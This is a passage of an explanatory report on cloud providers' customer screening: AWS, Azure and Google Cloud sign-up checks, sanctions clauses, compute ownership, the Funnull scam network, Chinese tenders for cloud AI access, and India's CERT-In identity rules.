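# De facto global know-your-customer standards set by the largest cloud companies

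## What customer screening is and how companies could standardize it without a treaty

A seller uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the seller may serve it. Banks have done these checks for decades. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, do some of them too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud do so in dozens of countries. Such companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers.

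De facto harmonization means that practices are similar in many places because companies choose them, without a treaty or matching laws. Suppose a drug-discovery firm wants to rent AI chips from AWS in São Paulo and Frankfurt. AWS has a group of data centers near each city, which it calls a region, and one account gives access to both. The firm's majority owner is on a US sanctions list but not on any UN or EU list. Brazilian law enforces UN sanctions but not US ones, and German law enforces UN and EU sanctions. If AWS refuses the firm in both cities, a US government decision has determined who may rent a computer in Brazil, without a treaty or any action by the Brazilian legislature. Repeated across enough countries and customers, such refusals would amount to de facto harmonization. If AWS instead applies different standards in Frankfurt and São Paulo, national law still determines who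 may rent.

### The steps of a check

A seller begins by identifying the customer. It collects a legal name, an address, a registration number and the name of whoever opens the account. It then checks these details against a source the customer did not write, such as a company register or a passport. A payment card shows that someone will pay the bill but gives the seller little information about who will use the machines.

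The seller next checks who owns the customer, because a company that isn't blacklisted can have an owner who is. It follows the chain of shareholders up to the people, or the parent company, at the top. Banks in the United States and the EU generally look for anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a corporate customer. The US Treasury, however, treats a company as sanctioned when sanctioned persons together own half of it or more, even if the company itself appears on no list. If three sanctioned shareholders each hold 20 percent, they own 60 percent together and the company is off limits, but a seller that used only the banks' threshold would miss them and serve it.

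Once the seller has the names, it compares them with the sanctions lists and, for advanced technology, with the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Transliteration and common surnames produce false matches, which someone has to clear by hand. The seller keeps checking after the sale because owners change and a customer who signed up as a small web shop may later ask for a thousand AI chips. If a check finds a problem, the seller refuses the order, suspends the account or closes it. This can stop a cloud customer's own systems from running, whereas a bank's customer would have their money frozen.

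Screening cloud customers is useful partly because the provider may otherwise know little about them. Koo and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services*, a background note for the OECD's competition committee, list self-service among the cloud's defining features: customers take server time and storage when they need it, without help from the provider's staff. Nobody at the company has to meet them. In the most basic kind of service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networking and runs whatever software it likes on top, so the provider also knows comparatively little about what the machines are doing. This arrangement suits a start-up with no money for servers, but it equally suits a hacker who wants to launch an attack from a reputable provider's address.

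Sanctions law gives companies a plainer reason to screen customers, since a US company can be penalized for serving a sanctioned customer even if it didn't know the customer was sanctioned. Export controls are another reason. An embargo on chips blocks shipments, but it does not by itself stop a company in the embargoed country from using the same chips over the internet. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring IaaS providers to identify their foreign customers, and a US rule of November 2026 directly addresses remote access to AI chips.

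### How much the three companies hold

The case for company-made harmonization rests on the companies' size, and one measure of size is how much customers spend with them. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AWS took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Alibaba and Oracle, the next largest, had 4 percent each. The three leaders' combined share of 61 percent was close to the 63 percent that Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) for a year earlier, when the market was worth $107 billion. Within the group, Google has gained what AWS lost. Some national markets are more concentrated. Amazon and Microsoft alone have held up to 80 percent in some of the largest OECD economies, according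 to Koo and Hogg.

The other measure is hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates who owns the world's leading AI chips. It counts them in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five US companies own over 70 percent of the total and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. However, the five include Oracle and Meta, and Meta has no cloud business.

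Together, Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, based on adding up their separate holdings. Google has about 5 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article on Epoch AI's data, gives just under 3.5 million for Microsoft and roughly 2.5 million for Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million.

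| Company | Share of cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | AI chips owned, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Approximate share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 26% | 2.5 | 12–13% |
| Microsoft | 19% | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Google | 16% | 5 | 25% |
| The three together | 61% | about 11 | about 55% |

The sum looks sound, because adding Meta's 2.25 million and Oracle's 1 million brings it to about 71 percent, the share Epoch AI published for the five companies. The figures for individual companies are less certain. For example, the estimate for Google's own chips, which make up most of its holding, ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The world's stock of AI computing power also tripled during 2025, so shares from the end of that year may already be out of date.

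The two columns of percentages measure different things. Synergy counts what customers pay for rented infrastructure of every kind, including storage and ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts AI chips by owner, whatever the owner does with them. Google can therefore be the smallest of the three by cloud revenue and the largest by chips, because only about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud. The rest serves its own research and products such as search and advertising. Microsoft, by contrast, earns revenue from some chips that are counted under other owners, because it rents them from smaller cloud companies and rents them on to its own customers.

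Customer screening applies only to rented chips, since a chip that Google uses itself has no customer to check. Excluding the half of Google's capacity that it keeps for itself reduces the three companies' total from 11 million H100-equivalents to about 8.5 million, a little over two fifths of the world total. Even that is probably too high, because Microsoft and Amazon also use chips in-house. Much of the remaining capacity goes to customers whose identity is already known. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small fraction of the computing power they use, and estimates that the two probably accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Identity checks are useful mainly for smaller renters, and no published figure shows how much of the capacity they use.

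### How a company's practice could become a rule

The best-known account of how rules spread without treaties comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe the European Union's influence on rules elsewhere, and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In what she calls the de facto effect, a company that sells in Europe adapts to European rules and then finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. For example, when Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's core rights to consumers worldwide. In the de jure effect, foreign governments then write similar rules into their own law. Exporters that have paid to meet the European standard often encourage this because they want their domestic rivals to pay to meet it too.

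Bradford argues that this happens only under five conditions. The regulating jurisdiction needs a market too large for companies to abandon, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to targets that cannot move out of its reach, and following different rules in different countries must be costly for companies. Cloud screening meets some of these conditions better than others.

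The US market seems easily large enough for Washington to play the role that Brussels plays in Bradford's account, but the mechanism differs. A Korean carmaker follows European rules so that it can sell in Europe, and could in principle leave that market. AWS, Microsoft and Google are American companies and cannot leave the United States in the same sense, so some of their worldwide uniformity is ordinary US law applied abroad. Most US sanctions programs bind American companies and their foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad, with Cuba and Iran the main exceptions. A Brazilian subsidiary that applied the entire US sanctions list would be going beyond what binds it directly, and de facto harmonization begins at that point. Outsiders would find that point hard to identify, because the subsidiary sells time on systems that its American parent helps to run, and the parent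 may not assist in a sale that it could not lawfully make itself.

There is little doubt that the US can enforce rules about whom large cloud companies serve. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay more than $3 million to settle US allegations that it had supplied software and services to sanctioned customers, many of whom had bought through resellers (firms that buy from a provider and resell to their own customers).

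Bradford's argument about strictness is harder to apply to sanctions. It works for products because one that meets the strictest rules usually meets the laxer ones too. A toy made without a banned plasticizer is legal whether or not a country bans the substance, so the manufacturer can follow the strictest law everywhere. But sanctions laws sometimes conflict. Since 1996, an EU regulation has forbidden EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Turning away a customer because of those sanctions can therefore be illegal in the EU, and in such cases no single worldwide policy can satisfy both laws.

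The analogy looks weakest on the condition that the target cannot move. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which leaves. Cloud customers resemble both. Koo and Hogg describe the technical, contractual and financial obstacles that hold an established customer in place, including the fees providers charge for moving data out. A firm with years of records on Azure will therefore tolerate many questions before it leaves, but such a firm would probably have passed screening anyway. A new applicant has nothing to migrate. If AWS refuses it, it can try a smaller American cloud, a local data center or Alibaba the same afternoon, and the applicants with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

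Varying the screening policy by country would be troublesome. Because one account can start machines in Frankfurt or São Paulo, a lenient check in one country would undo a strict check in another. A company that wants its strict check to be effective therefore has good reason to apply it at every sign-up. This is the strongest reason to expect uniform screening. But cloud companies can separate their services by country when a government gives them sufficient reason. AWS, for example, runs its service in mainland China as a separate partition with its own accounts and credentials.

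### The proposal to make cloud companies intermediaries

Bradford's theory concerns what companies do for their own convenience. Others argue that governments should enlist them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of this argument. It starts from the problem that governments were beginning to regulate the most powerful AI systems but relied largely on what AI companies reported about themselves. Training such a system takes data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and many developers rent these data centers rather than build them. The firm that rents out the chips therefore stands between the regulator and the developer, and it already has useful information.

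Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers secure their data centers against theft and attack, keep records of who uses how much computing power, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and cut off customers who break the rules. They pointed to other industries that do similar work for the state. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, telephone companies in some countries retain data on their customers, and banks keep records and stop illicit payments.

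Heim and colleagues thought the plan was technically feasible within limits. A provider could probably tell from billing data and basic measurements of hardware use whether a customer was training a large model, and how much computing power the job had used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. They limited the scheme to the few customers working at the largest scale, which would spare everyone else, such as a university department renting eight chips, the paperwork.

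The proposal built on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, under which the government had begun to draft rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers at the frontier of AI and to add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Their reasoning about who can observe what does not depend on the order, but the legal framework they expected to build on did.

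Heim and colleagues say the success of customer screening depends on adoption by many countries, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. They look to governments to solve this problem, rather than to companies acting unprompted. They also describe their banking precedent, the standards against money laundering, as internationally coordinated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further in calling for international coordination. It proposes a worldwide mechanism for halting dangerous training runs, which would include KYC for buyers of computing power, chip registries and production quotas.

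The companies that would screen customers may also have conflicts of interest. Several of them develop AI or have close ties to firms that do. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. Heim and colleagues argued that such a company should not escape oversight by treating its own use as internal. When it writes its screening policy without a regulator, its customers have some reason to ask whose risks the policy addresses.

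### Four questions

Whether the three companies have in fact standardized customer screening turns on four things that can come apart.

1. Whose rule does the company apply? AWS might refuse the firm in São Paulo because US law binds it, because Brazilian law does, or because its own terms go further than either. Only the last is harmonization by company choice.

2. Does the company apply the rule alike everywhere? An identical contract in forty countries is weak evidence if staff ask for ownership papers in some of them and accept a payment card in the rest.

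3. Whose computing power does the rule miss? The three companies own a little over half of the world's AI chips. The remainder belongs to others, and resellers can put a stranger between a hyperscaler and the person at the keyboard.

4. Did the companies shape what states later adopted? A law that resembles company practice may owe the resemblance to lobbying or imitation, or to a common model in banking regulation. The order of events helps to tell these apart, though a company that expects a law may also adopt its terms early, and then practice comes first even though the state was leading.

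## What AWS, Azure and Google Cloud ask of their customers

None of the three companies asks about shareholders in its ordinary sign-up steps, so the drug-discovery firm with the sanctioned majority owner could get most of the way through opening a cloud account before anyone asked who owns it. The firm would go through checks much like those of an online shop and then accept a contract in which, at AWS at least, it vouches for its own owners.

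### Opening an account

A new AWS customer enters an e-mail address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, and then a code that AWS sends to their phone. Applicants register as a person or a business. AWS gives both the same type of account with the same functions, but collects different billing details. Only applicants in India may face an additional verification step at this stage.

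Microsoft asks for a telephone number, a credit card or non-prepaid debit card, and a login from Microsoft or from GitHub, its site for sharing software code. It says it uses the number and the card to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots," which doesn't rule out sanctioned shareholders.

Google Cloud puts more weight on consistency. The name, billing address and contact details must match the card issuer's records, and Google may reject prepaid cards, virtual cards and some business cards. Its systems also check the applicant's network connection and browser for signs of trouble. Applicants who owe Google money from an earlier account must pay before opening a new one.

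All three companies rely on identity checks that banks have already done. A bank has normally identified the cardholder before issuing a credit card, so a cloud company that accepts the card gets some benefit from that check without seeing any identity documents. This may be one reason why Microsoft and Google are wary of prepaid cards, which shops in many countries sell while asking buyers few questions. But the cardholder may be an employee with a company card, or the card may be stolen, and the cloud company can't learn from the card who owns the business.

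In 2026 AWS began offering some customers an easier way to sign up, with lighter checks. They use an existing login from Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon, confirm an e-mail address and enter contact details. AWS only "might" request payment information from them, although its general contract still makes a valid form of payment a condition of having an account. According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, these customers can't choose their region, sign an enterprise agreement or join the program for AWS's business partners, but they can activate the missing features later.

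### Requests for documents

Google Cloud asks some customers for a government photo ID and either a copy of the payment card or a bank statement. According to its help page *Verify Your Payment Information*, updated in May 2026, it does this "on rare occasions," when it has noticed suspicious activity in a billing account. The account keeps running during the review, but Google may suspend it if the documents don't arrive in time. Under a similar procedure, described in Google's *Verify payment information to continue*, the company deletes the documents after 90 days.

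Google makes this request only to confirm that the customer is the authorized owner of the payment method, not to determine whether it may lawfully serve that customer. A sanctioned businessman who paid with his own card and sent in his own passport would pass this check. Google would learn he was sanctioned only if someone then compared the passport with a sanctions list.

Microsoft's reviews are harder to describe, because the best evidence comes from customers' complaints on its support forum. *Your subscription and services will be deleted* (Sportvy Teknoloji, 2024) lists what Azure's support staff requested after a payment problem: social-media or GitHub profiles, an identity card, proof of the billing address and a detailed description of the planned use. Only the last item concerns how the customer would use the machines. *Azure Subscription Disabled* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a start-up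 that Microsoft's program for new companies had fully verified. According to the post, Azure's account reviewers then disabled its subscription and replied that they could not verify the account. Both posts give one side of a dispute, and two complaints can't show how often such reviews happen. If Nguyen is right, one part of Microsoft didn't rely on a check that another part had made.

Microsoft runs a more formal check on businesses that want to move their existing telephone numbers to the phone service in Teams, its workplace chat program. They must first submit company information and supporting documents. Microsoft's *Know Your Customer (KYC) required for Teams Phone porting requests* extended this requirement to all markets, to satisfy regulators and to prevent spam calls and voice fraud. By comparison, a customer can start renting Azure servers with only a card and a telephone number.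 Telephone regulation probably explains most of the difference, but Microsoft already has a worldwide procedure for collecting business documents, so the lighter check on Azure customers reflects a choice.

### Sanctions clauses and the law behind them

US sanctions law determines which customers the three companies must refuse, and it bars them from the few territories under a full US embargo. But it doesn't require a cloud company to collect a telephone number or ask for a passport. The companies chose those steps themselves, mostly to keep out fraudsters and people who don't pay.

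AWS uses its contract to cover part of the gap between the legal duty and the sign-up check. Under the Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, every customer warrants that neither it, its bank, nor anyone who owns or controls either of them is subject to sanctions or on a government list of restricted parties. The agreement names the lists of the UN Security Council, the United States, and the European Union and its member states. The drug-discovery firm's majority owner is on a US list, so the firm can't truthfully accept the agreement in São Paulo or in Frankfurt. If it accepts anyway, it is in breach from the first day and AWS may suspend it.

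The clause goes further than US sanctions law. A Brazilian company whose owner appears only on an EU list can't give the warranty, even though neither American nor Brazilian sanctions law forbids AWS to rent it a server. The clause also covers the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export-license list. AWS has long held that providing cloud services is not an export-controlled activity. On that view an organization on the Entity List could lawfully rent computing power, but AWS's contract excludes it. AWS published this position before the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips changed the law for some customers, and until then, at least, this part of the clause was a private standard.

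Another sentence in the clause extends American law abroad more directly, by requiring each party to comply with all applicable trade laws, "including all such laws and regulations that apply to a U.S. company." Read broadly, this obliges a Brazilian customer to observe American embargoes that Brazil hasn't imposed. But "applicable" could also mean that the customer must obey only the laws that already bind it. AWS also makes customers solely responsible for ensuring that their use of the service is compliant, including where they store and process their data.

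Microsoft and Google also require customers by contract to comply with US export controls. A customer who intends to break the rules will readily agree to them anyway. The warranty gives AWS grounds to close the account if it finds out, but finding out requires a separate check. The three companies don't publish how they match customers' names against the lists, how often they repeat the comparison or how many applicants they refuse, so outsiders can't tell how strictly they apply the standard.

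The contracts also give the companies wide discretion over existing customers. AWS may suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. It may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities." This wording lets AWS drop a customer at a government's request without waiting for a legal order, although the clause doesn't specify which governments count. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google may now suspend some customers immediately over a risk of non-payment, before they have missed a bill.

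### Countries, chips and AI models

Microsoft sells Azure in 140 countries and regions, and applicants whose country isn't on its list can't sign up. The United Nations has 193 members, so dozens of countries are missing. Sanctions can explain only a few of these absences. The rest more likely reflect tax, payment systems or a market too small to justify selling there, so a country's absence is poor evidence of a screening decision.

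AWS, Azure and Google Cloud each set a quota on how many machines with AI chips an account can run, and a new customer who wants many of them has to ask for an increase. AWS's agreement forbids customers to use the service in a way intended to exceed these quotas. Quotas ration scarce hardware and limit the bill that a fraudster can run up before anyone notices. A request for an increase also gives the company a chance to ask questions, and a customer who wants thousands of chips will usually be negotiating with a sales team anyway. The companies thus have commercial reasons to know their largest customers, but they know far less about someone who rents eight chips for a month.

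Access to an advanced AI model can bring further conditions, which may come from the model's developer. In Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* (2024), AWS said that customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, also had to accept the license of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That license prohibited access from China. OpenAI, by contrast, told Reuters that it didn't support its own services in China but that Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, operated under Microsoft's policies. Microsoft could therefore accept a customer that OpenAI would turn away. In October 2024, Google Cloud added a clause on generative AI safety and abuse to the suspension section of its terms.

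In 2024 Anthropic's rule depended on location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary could use Claude if it was in a supported country. In September 2025 Anthropic began excluding companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. No law required this. The rule is one of the clearest private standards in the business, and it depends on the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. A telephone code and a credit card don't identify that parent, so a cloud company that wants to enforce the rule needs more information than its ordinary sign-up collects.

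### Buying through a reseller

AWS's standard agreement forbids customers to resell the service, and authorized resellers have separate arrangements through its partner program. Ordinary customers may still build products on AWS for their own users, but AWS holds them responsible for those users and expects them to cut off any who break the rules. In practice, AWS screens the firm that opened the account and relies on that firm to know its own users. The Dutch cloud firm Fundaments has posted AWS licence terms that similarly make customers solely responsible for keeping their material legal.

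Resellers may face closer examination than their customers. Under Microsoft's *Verify your account information when you enroll*, a company that joins a partner program, including the one for resellers, submits documents so that Microsoft can confirm that it is allowed to do business under its name and is at the address it gave. Microsoft may also conduct background checks and send the company a questionnaire. These KYC checks establish that the reseller is a genuine business, but not how carefully it examines its own customers, which was the weak point in the sanctions case that Microsoft settled in 2023.

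Google has tried to establish a direct link with customers who buy Google Cloud from independent resellers. These customers also accept Google's own terms, unless they fall into an exempt category. Google introduced provisions for resold customers in October 2024, extended them to more products in 2025, and in July 2026 added a clarification about abuse by customers who aren't under its direct terms. The direct terms give Google contractual rights over customers it may never have dealt with, but Google can't identify those customers from the terms alone.

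### How far each company has one policy

The companies' requirements look like this side by side. "Not public" means that the company doesn't publish the information.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact details | E-mail address, contact details, telephone code | Microsoft or GitHub login, telephone number | Name, address and contact details that match the card issuer's records |
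| Payment | Valid payment method; the lighter sign-up may not ask for one at first | Credit card or non-prepaid debit card | Credit or debit card; prepaid and virtual cards may fail |
| Identity documents | Extra verification for some Indian accounts | In some reviews, according to users | On rare occasions, after suspicious activity |
| Proof of ownership | Not an ordinary sign-up step | Not an ordinary sign-up step | Not an ordinary sign-up step |
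| Sanctions and export terms | Customer warrants that it and its owners are on no restricted list | Customer must respect US export controls | Customer must respect US export controls |
| Resale | Ordinary customers may not resell | Resellers go through company checks | Resold customers accept Google's terms, with exemptions |
| Method of matching names against sanctions lists; number of refusals | Not public | Not public | Not public |

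"One policy" describes AWS's contract fairly well. A customer in Mexico now contracts with a Mexican company and arbitrates disputes in Mexico City, and a Brazilian customer arbitrates in São Paulo, but both give the same warranty about sanctions lists. AWS's special terms for EU customers change its liability for gross negligence but not the sanctions clause. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate system for customers who want their data and its operation to stay inside the EU, has its own sign-up, but AWS asks for the same payment method and telephone check there.

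Most differences between countries are small. Microsoft, for example, accepts only credit cards in Hong Kong and Brazil. The large exceptions are India and mainland China, whose laws impose their own identity rules.

Each company runs a light check on every customer but decides case by case whom to ask for documents, so checks vary more within a single country than the contracts suggest. For example, a start-up that triggers a fraud alarm may have to provide documents when another in the same city does not.

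The three companies' sign-up checks also resemble one another, probably because the companies face the same fraudsters and accept the same cards, rather than because one of them set a standard that the others followed. The checks have spread across the world as a way to prevent unpaid bills. They help enforce sanctions and security rules only to the extent that customers who break those rules also look like people who won't pay.

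### Funnull

Funnull Technology is an example of how these checks perform against a determined customer. The company, based in the Philippines, ran a content delivery network, a system of servers that deliver web pages to visitors. On May 29, 2025, the US government sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies around the world and sold them to criminals, who used them for fraudulent investment sites. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scams reported to the FBI. American victims had reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

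Amazon and Microsoft had known of the problem for months. The security firm Silent Push first wrote about it in October 2024. Its *Infrastructure Laundering* reports that by January 2025, Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had taken almost all of them down, but Funnull was acquiring new ones every few weeks.

Amazon told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it had already known of the addresses and had suspended every account it could link to them. It said the people behind the accounts had obtained them by fraud and never paid, so AWS was losing money and had every reason to stop them. It also complained that the researchers had not reported their findings through its abuse channel. Microsoft told the site that it enforced its rules whenever it detected violations, and also asked people to report suspicious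 activity.

Amazon's defense is plausible, but if Funnull never paid, the sign-up check failed at the task Amazon designed it for. Zach Edwards of Silent Push also argued that Amazon had caught Funnull more than 1,200 times without connecting the cases to a single buyer. He wanted cloud companies to reclaim all of such a buyer's addresses and ban it from renting more, which would require them to identify the customer behind the accounts. Suspending accounts one at a time comes too late for many victims. Richard Hummel of the network-security company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers can do their damage even if they hold an account for only an hour.

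The sanctions turned a breach of the companies' terms into a legal problem, because American companies may not deal with Funnull at all, but they did not end the abuse. On the day of the announcement, Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that Microsoft's addresses had disappeared from Funnull's network but that Amazon's had not, including one that seemed to date from 2023. Amazon answered that it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year and was looking into the new information. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts*, from mid-2025, warned that Western companies might still be hosting accounts of the sanctioned administrator. Comparing account holders with the sanctions list should catch such an account, provided it is in the administrator's real name.

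Microsoft's success didn't last. According to Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026), Microsoft addresses were back in the network for months at a time between June and November 2025. In April 2026 the criminals around Funnull were still obtaining accounts at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the internet-services company Cloudflare. Amazon had improved somewhat. In one case Silent Push followed, its addresses stayed in use for about a month, whereas some had earlier lasted five or seven months.

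Silent Push sells tools for detecting such networks, and not all its findings are equally reliable. It attributes $300 million in daily losses to the network, which would be more than $100 billion a year. *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on the same research, gives a total of more than $200 million. The findings about addresses are more reliable because anyone can observe which company's addresses a website uses, but they can't show what the cloud companies knew about the account holders.

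### The Chinese tenders of 2023 and 2024

According to Amazon, Funnull's accounts were fraudulent. In August 2024, Reuters reported that other customers were getting access more openly, through the tender documents that Chinese public institutions publish when they buy goods and services. Its reporters read more than 50 of these from the preceding year and found at least 11 state-linked organizations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS and went through Chinese intermediaries.

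Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* reports that Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which the US didn't allow companies to ship to China. A state-backed center for chip-design software spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan but told Reuters that it had not gone ahead. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an account that, according to its tender, would give access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100 chips. Others turned to Microsoft, including Sichuan University, which bought 40 million tokens of use of OpenAI's models on Azure through a local supplier (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use).

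None of this was illegal under the export rules of the time, which did not yet cover remote use. AWS replied that it complied with all applicable US laws, inside and outside China. It disputed the Fujian case, saying that most of the tender paid for skills training and that the small part for cloud services involved no restricted chips. Microsoft didn't respond. After Reuters approached Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts to explain that some services were unavailable in its China regions. It also removed several promotional posts, including one that had presented a Chinese gaming company as a user of Claude.

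The review is better evidence of demand than of large-scale access. The four AWS tenders add up to about 1.07 million yuan, or $150,000, and one of the buyers said it had dropped out. A tender also records what an institution meant to buy, which the Fujian case suggests can be far from what it used. The largest request in the review came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, for 500 servers with eight A100 chips each. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, which may have been Chinese.

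The documents show that the buyers didn't need to deal with AWS or Microsoft themselves, because the intermediary did. The university appeared only in a Chinese procurement database. Anthropic already banned users in China when the chip-design center paid for an account to reach Claude, so the license condition was not enough to deter the purchase.

Several of the rules have changed since then. Google's provisions for resold customers date from two months after the Reuters report, and Anthropic's ownership test dates from a year after that. The US rule of November 2026 now requires a license for some remote use of AI chips. For a purchase like Shenzhen University's, much would still depend on what the reseller knew about its customer and whether it passed that on.

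## India and mainland China: national laws that divide the policy

In most countries, a payment card and a phone verification code are enough to open an AWS account. In India, the applicant must also submit a government-issued document, and AWS gives no access until it has checked the document. AWS does this to comply with an April 28, 2022 order from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that responds to cyberattacks.

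### What India requires

When CERT-In investigated attacks, hosting companies sometimes couldn't supply the information it needed. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) obliged four kinds of business to register their customers: data centers, cloud providers, firms that rent out virtual private servers, and firms that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting from.

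For each customer, the provider must record a validated name, address and telephone number, the dates and purpose of the hire, and the IP addresses it has allotted. It must also record the e-mail address and IP address used to register, the time of registration, and the customer's "ownership pattern." It must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

CERT-In can order a provider to hand over information by a deadline it sets, even in near real time. The agency promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* to seek information case by case, after incidents, and said that only officers of at least Deputy Secretary rank could request system logs. At the time, refusing could bring a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300). Amazon's managers in India would take the prison term seriously, though the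 fine is trivial for the company.

CERT-In explained in its FAQs that, to record a customer's "ownership pattern", a provider need only note whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, with brief details of its key managers. The provider doesn't have to list shareholders. The FAQs aren't legally binding, so CERT-In could still insist on a stricter reading.

The industry objected within weeks. BSA (2022), a software association whose members include AWS and Microsoft, wrote to the Indian government that cloud companies already collected payment and contact details and confirmed them with a one-time code. It argued that this should be enough because banks and telephone companies had already identified the people behind the cards and numbers. It also doubted that more data would deter criminals and warned that keeping personal details for five years could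 conflict with providers' privacy obligations. In a joint letter quoted in *Lobby Groups Write to Govt, say CERT-In Directions Will Make it Difficult* (Sur, 2022), several business groups predicted "a disjointed approach to cybersecurity across jurisdictions."

BSA was in effect asking India to accept the companies' worldwide practice as its legal standard. The argument has some force in India, where people generally have to show identity documents to get a bank account or a SIM card. But Funnull's accounts at Amazon had passed the same kind of checks, and CERT-In mainly wanted to trace customers after an attack, when a stolen card would lead investigators to the person it was stolen from.

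On June 27, 2022, just as the directions were due to take effect, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed the validation of names, addresses and telephone numbers to September 25, but did not exempt the companies from it.

### How the companies carry out the Indian rule

AWS includes the Indian requirements in its normal sign-up. According to its *Manage accounts in India*, anyone with an Indian contact or billing address must choose a main purpose for the account and an ownership type. A company must also name one senior manager, such as a director or head of operations. These questions match CERT-In's narrow explanation of ownership almost exactly.

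The applicant then picks a document. Individuals can use a voter card, a driving license or a PAN card, which shows their Indian tax number. Businesses can use a PAN card or a certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name matches the account exactly. Customers who later change their name, address or document may have to pass the check again.

CERT-In let cloud companies decide which documents count, and they have decided differently, so an applicant can be accepted by one company and rejected by another. In a post on AWS's help forum, *Unable to Complete AWS Customer Verification*, a customer complained that the system wouldn't take Aadhaar, the national identity number that most Indians have, and that they had no other accepted document. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company working under the same directions, prefers Aadhaar. In *Customer validation*,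 it tells Indian customers to verify themselves with Aadhaar and a code sent to the phone linked to it.

Google's procedure is known mainly from its customers. In the forum thread *Being an Indian individual, how can i setup and verify billing*, a user called goga quoted a message from Google asking for a registration document, such as a certificate of incorporation or a partnership deed, and a recent utility or telephone bill. The user was an individual and had no registration document. In another thread, *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)*, a forum member advised that a company needs a business document and the identity card of an authorized representative, who need not be the owner or a director. Neither thread mentions CERT-In. Google also asks for documents in other countries when it suspects fraud, so these requests may not all come from the Indian rule.

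Microsoft publishes less about its direct customers in India, but it requires resellers to enter a registration number for every business customer in 26 countries. In India this is the Permanent Account Number (PAN). The list of countries includes Brazil, Poland and the United States but not Germany. Most of the numbers are tax numbers, so the requirement seems to come from tax administration and has no visible link to CERT-In.

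### Real names and Chinese operators

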